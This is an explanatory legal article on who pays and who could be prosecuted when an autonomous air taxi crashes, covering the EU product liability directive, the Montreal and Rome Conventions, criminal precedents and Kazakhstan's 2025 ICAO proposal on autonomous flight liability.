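European Union Directive 2024/2853 sets new rules on liability for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether a company installs it in an aircraft or provides it over a network. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole aircraft. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects in updates they control.

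The directive should help families who cannot analyse the software themselves. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that what it needs to prove is likely. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

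Unless national law removes this defence, companies can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. A developer might use this defence for a learning system that failed in a situation no known test would have revealed. The court would then have to decide whether nobody could have found the fault or the developer had not looked hard enough.

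Judges must also decide how safe an autonomous aircraft has to be. One might crash half as often as a piloted aircraft but sometimes hit a clearly visible crane that any pilot would avoid. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public could reasonably expect the aircraft to avoid the crane, so its lower crash rate would not necessarily protect the manufacturer.

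An aircraft that entered service before the deadline stays under the EU's 1985 rules, which do not mention software. In the UK, victims can sue for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission expects automation to lead to more claims against manufacturers and thinks both areas of law need review. It began a separate project on product liability in 2025.

### An air taxi crash in another State

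Suppose an autonomous air taxi weighing 900 kg takes off from State A, where its operator is based, with one passenger bound for State B. The software misreads a sensor and the aircraft falls on a street in State B, killing the passenger and a bystander. A company in State C wrote the software. The operator's supervisor checked the aircraft before departure but could not intervene in the flight. Suppose also that each family's loss is $3 million.

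Both States belong to the Montreal Convention, so the operator owes the passenger's family the first $202,500 whatever the cause. It also owes the remaining $2.8 million unless it proves the negligence defence. The family may sue in State B, the destination, or in State A, where the operator is based.

How much the bystander's family can recover depends on State B's law. If State B imposes strict liability without a limit, the family can recover the full $3 million without proving negligence, so it may be in a better position than the passenger's family. If both States are bound by the 1952 text of the Rome Convention, the operator might owe only $40,000, according to the ICAO Secretariat's currency conversion.

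Either family could sue the manufacturer or the software company for the rest. If State B's law implements the new EU directive and the aircraft entered service in 2027, each company could be liable for the full loss, and the families could collect from either. Elsewhere, a family might have to show that the software company was negligent, using source code and test records held in State C.

A family would struggle to get compensation from the supervisor. They would have to show that the supervisor made a mistake that contributed to the crash, such as ignoring a sensor warning before take-off. Even if they did, few supervisors could pay $3 million.

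| Possible defendant | Claim by the passenger's family | Claim by the bystander's family |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | No proof of fault needed; above 151,880 SDR, the operator can escape by disproving negligence | Depends on State B; often no proof of fault needed, but the Rome Convention limits the amount |
| Manufacturer | Must usually prove a defect | Must usually prove a defect |
| Software supplier | A defect under the new EU rules; elsewhere perhaps negligence | The same |
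| Supervisor | Must prove negligence; can use the carrier's limits and defences if acting within the job | Must prove negligence; the Rome Convention bars the claim where it applies, except for deliberate harm |

The families can be paid long before the companies agree on what went wrong. Suppose the operator loses its negligence defence and pays both families in full, a total of $6 million. Both treaties leave it free to recover money from others. If a court then finds the software supplier 50% responsible, the manufacturer 30% and the operator 20%, in principle the supplier owes the operator $3 million, the manufacturer owes it $1.8 million, and the operator bears the remaining $1.2 million.

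But the operator may have signed a contract that caps the supplier's liability at $500,000. The operator would then recover only $2.3 million and bear $3.7 million, even though the court found it the least responsible. The families would still be paid in full unless the operator ran out of money. Stovold and Wilson expect early lawsuits to focus on software design and how to divide responsibility among companies.

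### Who could be prosecuted

Some minor safety offences do not require proof of fault, but manslaughter and similar crimes do. A prosecutor in State B would have to find a person or company whose conduct before the flight was bad enough to be criminal.

The convictions that followed the Überlingen collision suggest how courts might assign liability when nobody was flying. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company of negligent homicide. Three were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The case concerned how the company ran its night shift, and neither a pilot nor the controller on duty was a defendant. Prosecutors could similarly charge an air taxi company's managers if they kept a fleet in service after repeated warnings about its sensors.

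In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have braked, whereas an aircraft supervisor who could not intervene would have a much stronger defence. The supervisor might still face charges over a pre-departure check.

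The evidence would differ for each possible defendant:

- **The operator and its managers:** maintenance records, reports of earlier incidents, and messages showing who knew about a danger and decided to continue flying.
- **The manufacturer and software company:** test results, safety analyses, and what employees told the regulator when they sought approval.
- **The supervisor:** completed checklists, the alerts on the screen, and how much time and authority the supervisor had to respond.

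Investigators could also replay the flight by running the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software. This might show why the aircraft descended, but not whether anyone knew beforehand that it could. Accident investigators often cannot help a prosecutor with that question, because ICAO's rules make prevention the sole purpose of their work and restrict the use of some records in court.

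Under UK law, a company commits corporate manslaughter only if the way it organized its activities was a gross breach of its duty of care and caused a death. Senior managers' decisions must also be a substantial part of that breach. If a team tested its software carefully but missed a rare fault, the company would probably not be guilty. There may then be nobody to convict, which is the right outcome, just as it is when a careful pilot has an accident.

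For lesser offences, the Law Commission found the UK's provision on breaches of aviation safety rules unnecessarily complicated and unclear about defences. It recommended reform even though prosecutions are rare. Weightmans, a UK law firm, reports that the Commission provisionally favoured keeping criminal liability with operators in its earlier consultation.

A hacker who caused the crash would seem easier to prosecute, but older hijacking laws may not cover the attack. The UK offence requires the hijacker to be on board and to use force or threats. A 2010 treaty, the Beijing Protocol, covers people who seize an aircraft remotely by "technological means". The UK has signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and the Law Commission recommends updating the UK offence to match. Other UK offences, including murder, might still apply to the hacker.

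If the suspects are software engineers in State C, State B would have to request their extradition. States usually agree only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, so a difference in their laws on negligence could prevent a trial.

### Kazakhstan's proposal and the Assembly's response

Kazakhstan submitted its proposal, *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025), to ICAO in July 2025. Kazakhstan argued that responsibility might be spread among operators, manufacturers and software developers, and that courts in different countries might divide it differently. It feared that this would affect insurance, accident investigations and compensation.

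Kazakhstan proposed that ICAO first write legal guidance for regulators, manufacturers and operators and then, if States agreed, explore either a protocol to the existing treaties or a new convention. Either instrument could define new accountable roles, such as "autonomous operator" and "software manager", assign duties to pay compensation and clarify the "legal standing of non-human agents".

The role of software manager could be useful because the liability treaties do not address software companies. The role of autonomous operator is harder to justify. If it means the company running the flights, that company is already liable as the carrier or operator. If it means the machine, victims would have a claim against something with no money. Giving software legal standing would create the same problem unless someone had to insure the software, and companies might use that standing to avoid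 paying.

The Assembly's Legal Commission discussed the proposal that September. According to ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission on the General Section* (2025), the Secretariat thought that the existing study group on pilotless aircraft could cover the questions. The "vast majority" of delegations that spoke agreed that the questions were important and supported this approach. One delegation wanted ICAO to consider treaties on crime as well as compensation, and another suggested a discussion at a 2026 forum for government lawyers. Only one is recorded as doubting that common liability rules would help.

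Kazakhstan won agreement that the subject mattered, but not a separate group or a commitment to write a treaty. In 2022, the Secretariat had similarly proposed sending the Dominican Republic's paper on liability for remotely piloted aircraft to the same study group. Stovold and Wilson see no sign that ICAO will pursue Kazakhstan's idea before the next ordinary Assembly in 2028.

### What strict liability leaves unsolved

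Kazakhstan asked who pays when a learning system influences a decision. The best initial answer is that the carrier or operator pays, because strict liability already compensates victims without finding a pilot at fault. The carrier or operator can dispute the cost with its suppliers later. The Law Commission concluded that the UK's strict liability rules, including those based on the Montreal Convention, will continue to work for aircraft without a pilot on board.

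This reply does not cover a passenger's claim above 151,880 SDR, where the carrier's negligence still matters. It also does not cover bystanders in countries without strict liability, or bystanders whose compensation the Rome Convention caps.

States could protect passengers on the first international flights without a new treaty. The Montreal Convention allows a carrier to waive its defences, and in the 1990s many airlines similarly waived the low liability limits in an older treaty. A State could grant special authorization only to operators that promise not to use the negligence defence. A State not bound by the Rome Convention's limits could also require operators to accept unlimited strict liability for damage on the ground.

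Such promises are worth little if the operator cannot pay. The Law Commission wants the UK's review of drone insurance to consider the risk of each operation, insurers' access to data and cover for war risks. Some respondents to its consultation thought insurance should depend more on an operation's overall risk than on the aircraft's weight. A light air taxi over a crowded street can cause more harm than a heavier cargo aircraft over the sea, but the Rome Convention would set a lower liability limit for the air taxi.
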